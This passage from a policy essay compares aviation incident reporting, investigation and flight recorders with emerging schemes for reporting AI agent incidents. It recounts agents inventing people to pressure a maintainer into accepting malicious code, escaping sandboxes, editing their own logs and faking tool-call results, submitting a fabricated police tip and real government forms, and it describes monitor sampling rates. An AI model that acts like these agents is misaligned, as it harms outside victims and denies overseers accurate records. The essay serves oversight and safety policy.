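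The total depends heavily on what is counted. AISI could reasonably have counted 19 actions, 10 runs or a handful of incidents, and another institute might choose differently. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent, which tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. An agent also left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used, so the 10 runs weren't independent.

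The activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI stopped the runs within an hour and then reviewed all 122. It had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The FAA made a similar mistake when it left its helicopter routes unreviewed.

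### Anthropic's search through its own records

Anthropic's July 2026 scan found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 evaluation runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI's rate was one in 12, nearly 2,000 times higher, but the difference is weak evidence of how the models would compare under equal conditions. AISI gave every agent internet access, while Anthropic's tests were meant to be closed and were open only by mistake. A fairer rate would count only the runs in which Claude could reach the internet, but Anthropic doesn't appear to have published that number.

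The first scan was also incomplete because the AI agent used to find the relevant transcripts missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August while gathering records for METR, and they included a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to Claude for review. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

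In October, Anthropic disclosed less serious cases of unintended behaviour. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that Anthropic listed four types, including using basic software flaws to run commands, submitting forms that Claude should not have submitted, and getting around restrictions on public data. Anthropic said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact".

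The 20 visa applications became public at the same time. According to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), a State Department official said that an Anthropic model had submitted 19 of them in August 2025 and one in May 2026. Anthropic described a model that switched from a broken practice form to a real government one but did not name the agency, so it is unclear whether the two accounts describe the same runs. Calculating a rate from the State Department's count would also require the number of runs in which the model could have submitted a form.

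In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 invented a witness statement about an unsolved murder and submitted it to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July. A spam filter stopped the statement from reaching detectives. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, the model's instructions barred it from creating accounts or submitting anything destructive but did not mention forms. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable.

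Anthropic deserves credit for looking for minor cases, since airlines learn most from events that did no harm. But the 19 visa applications went undisclosed for more than a year, and the company began this review only after the Hugging Face break-in. Flight data monitoring would be much less useful if airlines reviewed the recordings only after another airline's plane had crashed.

### Choosing what people read

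Nobody can read 481 million transcripts, or even 9.2 million. According to ai.rud.is (2026), Anthropic's monitors checked 25% of the consequential tool calls from common coding agents, 0.2% of other traffic that involved tools, and about 0.02% of the rest. After a second filter, researchers read about 50 transcripts a week. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, something that happened 100 times would have only an 18% chance of appearing in the sample at all. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has since extended this monitoring to most internal use of agents.

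Most of what people learn therefore depends on the filter. Boston and colleagues based their filter on failure mode and effects analysis, a method from aerospace and other safety-critical industries in which engineers list the ways a system can fail and rank them by risk. Their version sorts findings into types and rates each type by severity (how bad the consequences are), probability (how likely the failure is to recur) and exposure (how much of the system it affects and for how long). It then ranks the results and assigns a response. The severity levels come from a US military safety standard.

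| Severity | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | The whole process is compromised | Stop automated processing and escalate |
| Critical | Results are materially wrong or miss something important | A person reviews them before anyone relies on them |
| Marginal | Results are worse but usable | Check a sample periodically |
| Negligible | Almost no effect | Handle automatically or defer |

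Multiplying the three ratings could rank a rare disaster below a common nuisance. If each rating runs from 1 to 5, a severe failure that is unlikely and confined to one component would score 5 × 1 × 1 = 5, while a formatting fault in every run might score 1 × 5 × 5 = 25. The method therefore sends every catastrophic or critical failure to a person, whatever its other ratings.

The monitors produced 10,453 findings on 220 runs of the faulty audit system. The method sent 243 of them to people and left the other 10,210 to automatic tracking, which cut the number people had to read by a factor of 43. But 220 of those 243 came from a quirk of the simulator, which counted hidden computer files as missing documents. Without that quirk, people would have had 23 findings to read.

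These numbers measure how much reading the method saves. They don't show that it selected the right findings, because the monitors couldn't distinguish documents with planted errors from clean ones. The researchers also tested the sorting on severity alone, since probability and exposure require data from a system in real use. A single monitor produced 10,057 of the findings by repeatedly reporting the same defect, so grouping identical findings would also have saved most of the work.

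A reviewer who finds something serious still has to learn why it happened. An airline's gatekeeper can ask the crew, and a developer can ask the engineers who set up the run. Anthropic also questioned Mythos 5 about the incident in which it had uploaded malicious software to a public registry. The model admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers, much as a pilot may speak more freely to a gatekeeper. But its answers were inconsistent, so they are weaker evidence than a record of its actions.

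### Obstacles to doing this with AI

The largest searches so far have covered developers' own tests and training, which pose no risk to customers' privacy. Customers' traces are more sensitive than flight data. An airline can remove the crew's names and still have a useful record of speeds and heights, but an agent's trace may consist largely of somebody's emails or medical records. In 2024 Anthropic published a method called Clio, in which a model summarises conversations and groups similar ones, and people see only groups above a minimum size. This protects users and reveals common patterns, but the size limit can hide the rare events that a safety reviewer wants to find. For safety review, it would be better to count defined events automatically and ask the customer's permission before a person reads a trace.

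Developers also have no agreed list of events. The US definition of a control incident covers only significant actions, which would leave out most low-severity events. AISI's and Anthropic's categories don't match. Even a simple total can be hard to obtain. In September, US congressman Casar complained that Anthropic had not answered his question about how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised container in the past year (Casar, 2026).

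Because developers replace their models so often, they may not see enough rare events to estimate a rate for any one model. They can partly compensate by turning each event into a test for later models. Anthropic recreated parts of its incidents in a simulation, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, did so about 30% of the time. They took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they might behave differently on real systems.

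Pooling data between developers could provide a larger sample, but competitors have reasons to refuse. Traces can reveal a customer's business or what an unreleased model can do, and regulators or litigants could use them against the company. The number of problems a company finds also depends on how hard it looks. Anthropic's searches led to weeks of bad headlines, while a competitor that never searched would have nothing to disclose. FAA staff described the same incentive, telling investigators that managers had discouraged them from reporting some problems because it made the facility "look bad".

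In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced an agreement under which its members share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Members can use it to warn each other, but not to find out whether their own agents misbehave more often than others do. A neutral organisation could make that comparison possible by collecting only each company's event count, number of runs and share of traffic checked, and returning an average without naming any company. Without the share of traffic checked, a company that found few events because it checked few runs would look safer than the rest.

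## Reporting incidents and near misses

Flight data can show that a crew descended too early, but often only the crew can explain why. On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 was approaching Washington's Dulles Airport in cloud. A controller cleared the Boeing 727 for its approach 44 nautical miles from the airport. The pilots took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet immediately, but the controller expected them to stay high enough to clear the hills. The aircraft hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board.

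Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their airline, which warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

The FAA set up a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to their regulator, so the FAA arranged for NASA to receive the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

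### From a report to an alert

Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). It has received more than two million reports since 1976 and now gets about 100,000 a year.

NASA first passes any reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached. Analysts, many of them retired pilots or controllers, read the rest within a few days and may phone the reporter for more detail. NASA then returns the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, stamped with the date as proof of filing, and keeps no copy. The analysts also remove dates, company names and other details that could identify someone.

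If a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it, such as the FAA, an airport or a manufacturer, but can't order them to act. NASA also publishes many of the anonymised reports in a public database and shares lessons from them in a monthly bulletin called CALLBACK.

Gabriel Accascina, a technology adviser and pilot, describes a typical report in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* He once flew through a corner of restricted airspace in California because another radio call had drowned out part of a controller's message. He thought the controller had cleared him to enter, but the instruction was to remain clear. The incident had no consequences, but the same misunderstanding could cause a collision in busier airspace.

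### What the immunity covers

The FAA will not fine a pilot or suspend a licence over a violation that the pilot has reported to NASA, if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot lacked the competence to hold a licence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they filed the report within 10 days of the violation, or within 10 days of when they knew or should have known about it.

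The pilot avoids the penalty, but the FAA can still find that the pilot broke the rule and keep that finding on record. This protection helps when the FAA learns of the mistake from a source other than the report, such as a controller. A separate regulation bars the FAA from using the NASA report itself as evidence against the pilot, again with exceptions for accidents and crimes.

### Just culture and other ways to report

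People in aviation call the principle behind these conditions "just culture". Under it, an airline or regulator does not punish people for honest mistakes that fit their training and experience, but it does punish gross negligence and intentional violations. James Reason, a British psychologist who helped popularise the idea in the 1990s, recommended asking whether another person with the same training might have done the same thing in the same circumstances. If so, punishing the person who made the mistake is unlikely to prevent a repeat.

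Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot, argues that who draws the line between an honest mistake and negligence matters more than where it is drawn. Staff may hesitate to report a mistake if they expect a manager or prosecutor to call it negligence.

Since 1997, US airlines have run Aviation Safety Action Programs, in which staff report safety problems to a committee with one member each from the airline, the union and the FAA. The committee decides by consensus whether to accept a report. If it does, the reporter may need extra training but avoids punishment. The committee knows who the reporter is, so it can follow up in ways that NASA can't after removing names from the reports it receives.

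Reporting is mandatory for some serious events. US operators must notify the NTSB immediately of any accident and of listed incidents such as a fire in flight. In the European Union, airline staff have 72 hours to report a listed occurrence, and the airline then has another 72 hours to tell the authorities.

### Why reports don't give rates

In 2001 Denmark gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment if they reported their mistakes. Reports to its air traffic service rose from about 15 the year before to 980 in the first year of the new system, because controllers started to report mistakes they would previously have kept to themselves.

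Nobody can calculate an accident risk from reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), because reporting is voluntary and many incidents go unreported. If 100 pilots report a confusing runway sign, NASA knows that at least 100 pilots were confused, but the true number might be 150 or 10,000. A rise in reports may come from a new hazard, more flights or a bulletin that reminded people to report.

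A second source of reports can help estimate how many events occurred. Suppose pilots report 60 events of some kind and controllers report 40, with 20 events on both lists. The controllers' list contains a third of the pilots' events, so if the two groups report independently, it probably contains about a third of all events. The estimated total is then 40 × 3 = 120, although the two lists together contain only 80. The estimate is too low if memorable events are more likely to appear on both lists.

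In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. Most of the reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Regulators could similarly estimate the share of AI incidents that are reported if they collected reports from both developers and the organisations whose systems AI agents entered.

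### Databases built from news stories

The AI Incident Database is the best-known attempt by people outside AI companies to collect reports of AI incidents. Members of the public submit news articles, and editors at the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative sort them by incident, label them and publish them. By September 2023 the database held 2,813 reports of 547 incidents, according to *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). One entry from that year concerned an eating-disorder charity's chatbot that reportedly gave harmful dieting advice.

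Another catalogue, the AIAAIC Repository, is also based on press reports but classifies harms differently, so researchers can't easily combine the two. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor based on international news and acknowledges that it captures only some incidents, according to Eurasia Review.

These catalogues are useful for finding the kinds of harm that AI systems cause in public. But an ASRS report comes from someone who was there, while a news story depends on a journalist hearing of the event. A press report also seldom includes the agent's instructions, permissions or tool calls, which an engineer would need to prevent a repeat. Wei and Heim found that the databases lacked both this information and industry support. Eight of the nine safety-critical industries they examined had reporting systems beyond independent databases of this kind.

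### Newer voluntary schemes

Several newer schemes ask developers to report from the inside. The table compares them with the ASRS.

| Scheme | Who receives reports | What counts | Timing | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | NASA | Almost any safety concern, except accidents and crimes | 10 days to qualify for immunity | No FAA penalty for an inadvertent violation |
| AI Incident Database | Editors at a non-profit | AI harms described in public sources | No deadline | None |
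| SAFE draft | An exchange run by an industry-led alliance | Unauthorised access, leaks of confidential data and some near misses | Four business days | None |
| OpenAI's framework | OpenAI's senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide what to investigate | Misaligned behaviour by OpenAI's models | Publication can come before the investigation | None |
| US guidance of October 2026 | Two federal centres | Control incidents and near misses | Public details as early as feasible | None |
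| White House process | Federal officials | Breaches, hacks and other incidents involving AI models | "Immediately" | Undecided |

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) copies the ASRS most openly. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presented the draft on 4 August and invited comments. Cisco, CrowdStrike, NVIDIA, Red Hat and Hugging Face were among the drafters. No version appears to have been adopted.

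Under the draft, members would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate, and report on their fixes within 90 days. Cybersecurity Dive reports that members would also have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of the customers' data. SAFE would look for failures that recur across companies and publish advice, possibly including tests and detection rules that anyone could reuse.

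Members would have to report an incident even if the agent thought it was in a simulation. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* quotes the rule: "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." This rule would have covered Anthropic's misconfigured tests.

SAFE's main weaknesses are its membership and its lack of legal protection. OpenAI and Anthropic were not in the alliance when it published the draft, and a member that reported an incident could face a lawsuit or an investigation over what it disclosed. The alliance hopes companies will take part anyway, because cybersecurity firms already share information about attacks. But those firms are usually describing what someone else did wrong, whereas a company reporting to SAFE would often have to describe its own mistake.

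After outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German software wiki, the company admitted that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). On 16 September, OpenAI published a disclosure framework along with six further incidents. In one, from October 2025, a model being tested on how well it cited public sources couldn't find the information it needed, so it uploaded a file to a hosting service and then tried to cite that file.

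The framework gives OpenAI's researchers a defined way to report such behaviour, and the company says it may publish before it has finished investigating. But OpenAI's own senior leaders decide which reports to pursue. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators.

### What counts as a control incident

The clearest definition so far comes from three US agencies: the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

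A control incident is a significant action by an AI agent that breaches a limit on the task or on human oversight, and that neither the agent's operator nor an adversary directed. The limit can be implicit, so an agent that places an order during a research task may cause a control incident even if nobody wrote "do not buy anything". Hoefer points out that an action counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

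A control incident is caused by an AI system, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system. An event can be both, as when an AI agent breaks into another company's servers. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists control incidents outside cybersecurity, including making unauthorised payments and moving physical equipment without permission. A near miss is an event that stopped short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

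The condition that no adversary directed the action can be hard to apply. Suppose one agent emails customer records to a stranger because a web page contained hidden instructions, and another sends the same records because it thinks this will help finish its task. Only the second is a control incident, although the customers suffer the same harm. The distinction helps engineers because the two failures need different fixes. But a company may not know the cause for weeks, so the distinction is a poor test for whether to report. SAFE's rule avoids this problem because it depends on what the agent did.

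The agencies ask companies to notify affected parties, meet any legal reporting duties, and then voluntarily send information on control incidents and near misses to centres at NIST and the NSA. Companies should also share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as they can. The reports should explain the unsanctioned actions and any damage to systems.

The guidance offers less help to organisations that an agent harms. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at Mitiga estimates that about half of the disclosed incidents reached outside parties, none of which were training or testing an agent at the time. He advises such organisations to keep their own access logs, because the agent can't write to those logs. Mitiga sells security services, but his advice is sound.

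MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans further guidance on AI malfunctions not caused by attacks and will examine what AI incident reports should contain. Eurasia Review suggests a short standard record that covers the agent's assignment and tools, what it did beyond them, how someone detected and stopped it, its effect on others, and the conditions for restarting.

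### The White House process

The White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work in October. It told developers, "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The group described reporting as a national security duty, but UA.News found no mention of how the government would check compliance or punish a company that failed to report (*US requires AI companies to report incidents*).

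The task force is considering a mandatory rule, and its recommendations are due by February 2027. Its head, Jay Clayton, wants a process for companies and agencies to identify harm quickly and coordinate their response, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. His deputy, Scott Kupor, has said the government won't rely only on what companies report about themselves.

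Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that the task force has also urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. Emergent is a software vendor, and its account needs confirmation from an official source. If the account is right, the White House is moving towards the bargain that the FAA made with pilots.

### Reporting laws and the Hugging Face breach

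When Wei and Heim surveyed the field in July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. California and New York have since passed their own laws.

| Law | Who receives reports | What counts | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | "Critical safety incidents", mostly involving death, injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
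| New York's RAISE Act | An office in the state's financial regulator | Largely follows California's approach | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights law | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | In force since August 2025 |

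California keeps the reports out of public records and will publish anonymised summaries from 2027. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* mentions a Senate bill that would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, when California's law was already in force. But state officials said the breach did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief published in September by the AI governance institute GovAI.

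The text of the law suggests why. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two, theft of a model and loss of control over one, count only if someone is injured or killed. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and there is no sign of damage on that scale.

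The fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, comes closest. The agents escaped their sandbox and altered some of their own transcripts, but the deception must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A state official could reasonably decide that this breach did not show that.

California's threshold therefore works more like the NTSB's accident rule than like the ASRS. It covers events that are already disasters, or nearly so, and misses most of their precursors. EU law did somewhat better, since OpenAI notified the EU authorities. But GovAI points out that the EU does not require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share what they learned with one another.

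GovAI would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Developers would have to preserve specified data, and agents would be easier to trace to their operators. Officials would check that companies carry out the fixes they promise, and independent investigators would handle serious cases. GovAI also recommends piloting safe harbour arrangements, which protect a company from some consequences of what it reports.

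A law that requires developers to report near misses needs to define them carefully. If every failed attempt by an agent to open a forbidden web page counted, a large developer might have to file thousands of reports a week, and officials could miss the important ones. Legislators could require prompt reports when an agent gets past a security control, and leave minor cases to voluntary reports or a quarterly count.

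### Deadlines that start at discovery

Most reporting deadlines start when a company discovers an incident, so they do little to limit how long discovery takes. Anthropic took 72 days to discover that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, and another nine days to tell them. If California's deadline had applied, Anthropic would have met it easily, even though the police waited 81 days. A limit of 72 hours after discovery would still have allowed a 75-day wait.

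Other delays have been as long. According to the Mitiga executive, OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach, and Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had broken into other companies' systems. If a 72-hour deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, a company that searches its logs once a year could meet the deadline every time and still report some incidents a year late.

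The ASRS conditions partly address this problem, because a pilot's 10 days to report can start when the pilot should have known about the violation. An AI rule could likewise start the reporting period when a reasonable monitoring system would have found the incident. Regulators would have to define reasonable monitoring, but they could begin with a simple standard, such as checking all internet traffic from test environments within a week.

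### Wider coverage

Reports from a few large developers would miss a growing share of AI use. Matias and Zhang cite a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. When such a model runs on a private computer, its developer has no logs to search, so users, victims or security researchers would have to report the incident.

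Dixon and Frase propose three channels for reporting AI incidents, all using the same format. Companies would have to report certain incidents, professionals could report others voluntarily, and members of the public could report what they had seen. Dixon and Frase based the proposal partly on US healthcare, where voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that could not be compared.

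Wei and Heim also favour several channels, but their reason is that learning requires people to speak freely, while accountability requires penalising those at fault. If one regulator tries to do both, the threat of a fine discourages candid reports. Aviation handles this by keeping the channels separate. The FAA alone has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, in addition to its enforcement work.

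### Who should receive the reports

Accascina accepts the comparison between SAFE and the ASRS but thinks the draft leaves out the most important part, which is that NASA is a public body with no commercial interest in what pilots report. SAFE would be built around its member companies, with governments as "non-controlling observers" and no international public institution involved. Companies close to the leading AI markets would end up defining what counts as an incident and who sees the lessons.

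He wants reports to stay confidential and lessons to be public by default, with narrow exceptions that someone else can review. The company involved could correct errors and point out risks, but it would not decide alone whether publication was safe. He wants bodies such as the OECD to help shape the categories from the start. As a warning, he cites the system that manages internet names and addresses, which took almost 20 years to leave US government oversight.

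A reader, Justin Philip Flores, replied that SAFE had a more basic problem. Controllers can see an aircraft stray into restricted airspace whether or not the pilot reports it, but the public learns of most AI incidents only when a company chooses to disclose them. Flores asked what SAFE could offer in that situation. Accascina answered that it would at least provide a common system of record, "rather than no system at all".

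His answer is partly right, because even an incomplete record can reveal a hazard, and the ASRS has never had a complete one. But a few reports from companies that have little to hide would be a poor guide to the industry. SAFE would be much more useful if OpenAI and Anthropic joined.

In the United States, NIST's AI centre, CAISSI, comes closest to playing NASA's role. It is one of the two centres that receive voluntary reports under the October guidance and, like NASA, it can't fine anyone. But Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes an office with a budget of $10 million a year, no permanent director and no recent published research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. Companies may hesitate to confide in a body that answers to the officials who are threatening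 consequences, and outsiders may doubt that it will publish findings that embarrass the industry.

### Whether a company should get immunity

The FAA gives up little when it forgives a pilot who reports a mistake, because the mistake was honest, the pilot was at risk in the same aircraft, and the FAA might never have heard of it otherwise. An AI company, by contrast, chooses how much to spend on safeguards, profits if it moves faster, and often exposes other people to the danger. Flores doubted that legislators would offer immunity to AI companies after a summer of containment failures.

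The argument for giving incident reports some protection is also strong. A candid report sets out what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it. As Hoefer notes, a plaintiff or prosecutor would find this as useful as a safety researcher would. Without protection, lawyers will probably keep such reports short and vague.

Suppose disclosing an incident would cost a company $10 million in fines, lawsuits and lost business, while being caught hiding it would cost $50 million. If there is a 10% chance of being caught, hiding the incident costs $5 million on average, so a company that cares only about money will hide it. A legislator can change that by cutting the cost of disclosure below $5 million, or by raising the chance of discovery above 20%, so that hiding costs more than $10 million on average. When incidents are harder for outsiders to detect, a government has to offer companies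 more immunity to get them to disclose.

Under the FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, an airline can avoid a fine for an inadvertent violation if it reports the violation before the FAA finds out, stops it immediately, and gets the FAA's approval for a plan to prevent a repeat.

A condition such as stopping a violation immediately protects the public only if the regulator enforces it. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed under the programme that it had flown 46 Boeing 737s without required inspections for fuselage cracks. The local FAA office accepted the disclosure, although the airline kept flying some of the aircraft for days. FAA inspectors took the case to Congress, and in 2008 the agency proposed a $10.2 million fine, which Southwest later settled for $7.5 million.

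An AI version would need a careful definition of "inadvertent". By definition, the operator does not direct a control incident, so every company could claim that its agent's action was inadvertent. The test should apply to the company's own decisions. Anthropic and its contractor did not know that their test machines were connected to the internet, which looks like an honest mistake. If a company left an agent running after learning that it had reached a real target, that decision would not be inadvertent.

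The ASRS also excludes accidents. An AI reporting system with the same rules would therefore have given OpenAI no immunity for the Hugging Face breach, which harmed another company. It would have covered earlier events of the same kind that harmed nobody, such as an agent that escaped its sandbox and went no further. This is a sensible limit on immunity for companies. Waiving a fine for a near miss costs the public little and may prevent a later breach, while immunity after real harm could leave the victims to pay for the damage. Victims should be able to sue in either case.

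Individual staff need a different kind of protection. AI engineers have no licence to lose, as pilots do, so they are more likely to fear retaliation from their employer or breaking a confidentiality agreement. California's law forbids large AI developers from retaliating against certain employees who report serious dangers, but a contractor who notices a misconfigured test may not be covered. A neutral body could accept reports directly from engineers, contractors and testers, remove their names and send out alerts, as NASA does for aviation. Outsiders would then have another way to learn about problems that a company had not disclosed.

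## Recorders and independent investigation

A confidential report contains only what someone noticed and was willing to write down, and after a fatal crash there may be nobody left to write one. Airliners therefore carry two recorders that run throughout every flight. After an accident, investigators who work for neither the airline nor the regulator study the recordings.

### What flight recorders store

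The flight data recorder stores measurements such as height, speed, engine power and the positions of the controls. US rules require at least 88 of these on newer airliners, and the recorder keeps the last 25 hours. The cockpit voice recorder records the pilots' microphones, the radio and cockpit sounds such as alarms and switch clicks. Each recorder's memory sits in an armoured case that must survive an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity and an hour in a fire at 1,100°C. The recorders from Air France 447 lay about 3,900 metres down on the Atlantic seabed for almost two years, and investigators could still use them to reconstruct the flight second by second.

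Many voice recorders on US airliners keep only the last two hours of audio. In July 2017 an Air Canada crew almost landed on a taxiway at San Francisco where four other airliners were waiting. The aircraft flew again before the airline's managers understood how serious the event was, and the recorder overwrote the audio. The NTSB recommended 25-hour voice recorders in 2018, and the FAA proposed a rule requiring them in 2023. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, and investigators lost that recording too because nobody cut the recorder's power in time. Congress then ordered airlines to fit 25-hour recorders by 2030.

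Pilots accept cockpit voice recorders partly because the law limits how the recordings can be used. The NTSB may publish relevant parts of a transcript but not the audio, and US courts can give the parties to a lawsuit only restricted access. Annex 13 requires states to reserve recordings and witness statements for the investigation, unless an authority decides that the benefit of releasing them outweighs the harm to future investigations.

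A crew can stop a flight recorder by cutting its power, though it can't edit the recording. On SilkAir flight 185, which crashed in Indonesia in 1997 with 104 people on board, the voice recorder stopped several minutes before the final dive and the data recorder shortly before it. Indonesia's investigators could not determine the cause. The NTSB, which took part because the Boeing 737 was built in the United States, thought the evidence pointed to a deliberate act by a pilot.

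### How an accident investigation works

Under Annex 13, the country where the crash happened leads the investigation. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft can each send a representative with access to the wreckage and records. The investigating authority must be independent of the aviation regulator, and its only purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. It should produce a preliminary report within 30 days and a final one within a year if possible.

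The NTSB belonged to the US Department of Transportation until 1975, when Congress separated them so that the board could criticise the department and the FAA freely. The board takes control of the wreckage and can compel companies to hand over records and compel witnesses to testify.

The NTSB has only about 400 staff, so it borrows expertise from the companies involved. The airline, the manufacturer and the unions can become parties to the investigation and provide engineers and pilots, but not lawyers or insurers. The FAA always takes part. The parties help to establish the facts and may suggest conclusions, but the board's own staff write the analysis and its members vote on the probable cause.

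This arrangement lets a company that may be at fault help collect the evidence, so the NTSB enforces strict rules. In December 2010, an American Airlines jet ran off the end of a runway at Jackson Hole, Wyoming. The airline's technicians downloaded the data from the recorder before the NTSB had it. The board found nothing missing or altered but still removed the airline from the investigation.

A finding of probable cause can embarrass an organisation, as it did the FAA after the Washington collision. But US law keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, so people who sue have to build their own case from the facts.

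The National Transportation Safety Board's main weakness is that it can't enforce its recommendations. The FAA must reply within 90 days, and the board publishes a rating of each response, but the FAA can still refuse to act or delay. The board's recommendation for 25-hour cockpit voice recorders became a requirement only after a second recording was lost and Congress passed a law.

### A recorder for AI agents

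In 2017 the researchers Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed fitting robots, including driverless cars and care robots, with an "ethical black box" that would continuously record what the robot sensed, what it did and relevant details of its internal state. An investigator needs much the same information about an AI agent that works through a browser.

The draft rules for SAFE, the proposed industry exchange for incident reports, would require members to preserve prompts, traces, tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that an agent's flight recorder is its harness, the software that passes the model's requests to its tools and returns the results. The harness is a good place for a recorder because every tool call goes through it.

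| What to keep | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Prompts and instructions | What people asked the agent to do and told it not to do |
| Model version and settings | Which model acted, since a provider may change a model without changing its name |
| Tool calls and results, with exact times | What the agent did, and in what order |
| Permissions and credentials | What the agent could do, and who had allowed it |
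| Copies of web pages and files that the agent read | Whether outside content influenced it |
| Monitor alerts and people's responses | Whether a safeguard worked, and what happened next |

Copies of the outside content an agent reads are easy to overlook. Rune Kvist-Dattani and Rajiv Dattani, co-founders of the AI insurance company AIUC, point out in SC Media that a web page may change or disappear after an agent reads it. Without a copy, investigators may be unable to tell whether hidden instructions on the page misled the agent. Under the US guidance of October 2026, whether the event counted as a control incident would depend on the answer.

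METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes other gaps in the records from the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. The investigators had to estimate those times, and they checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Most transcripts were also missing small pieces, often because an agent's computing environment had reset.

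The break-in also showed why a recorder should be kept where the agent can't alter it. Agents often edited the logs they could find on their own machines, but this did not affect the transcripts the investigators read, because a separate mechanism had written them. However, agents falsified some tool calls as they happened, so the transcripts contained fake results. A developer could catch this by comparing the transcripts with logs from the computers that received the agent's requests.

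Developers also need to keep records long enough to investigate incidents they discover late. Anthropic took 72 days to discover that one of its models had sent a false murder tip to the police. If it had kept records for only 60 days, the relevant ones would have been gone by then, just as a two-hour cockpit voice recorder can overwrite the audio that investigators need.

### What a trace can't show

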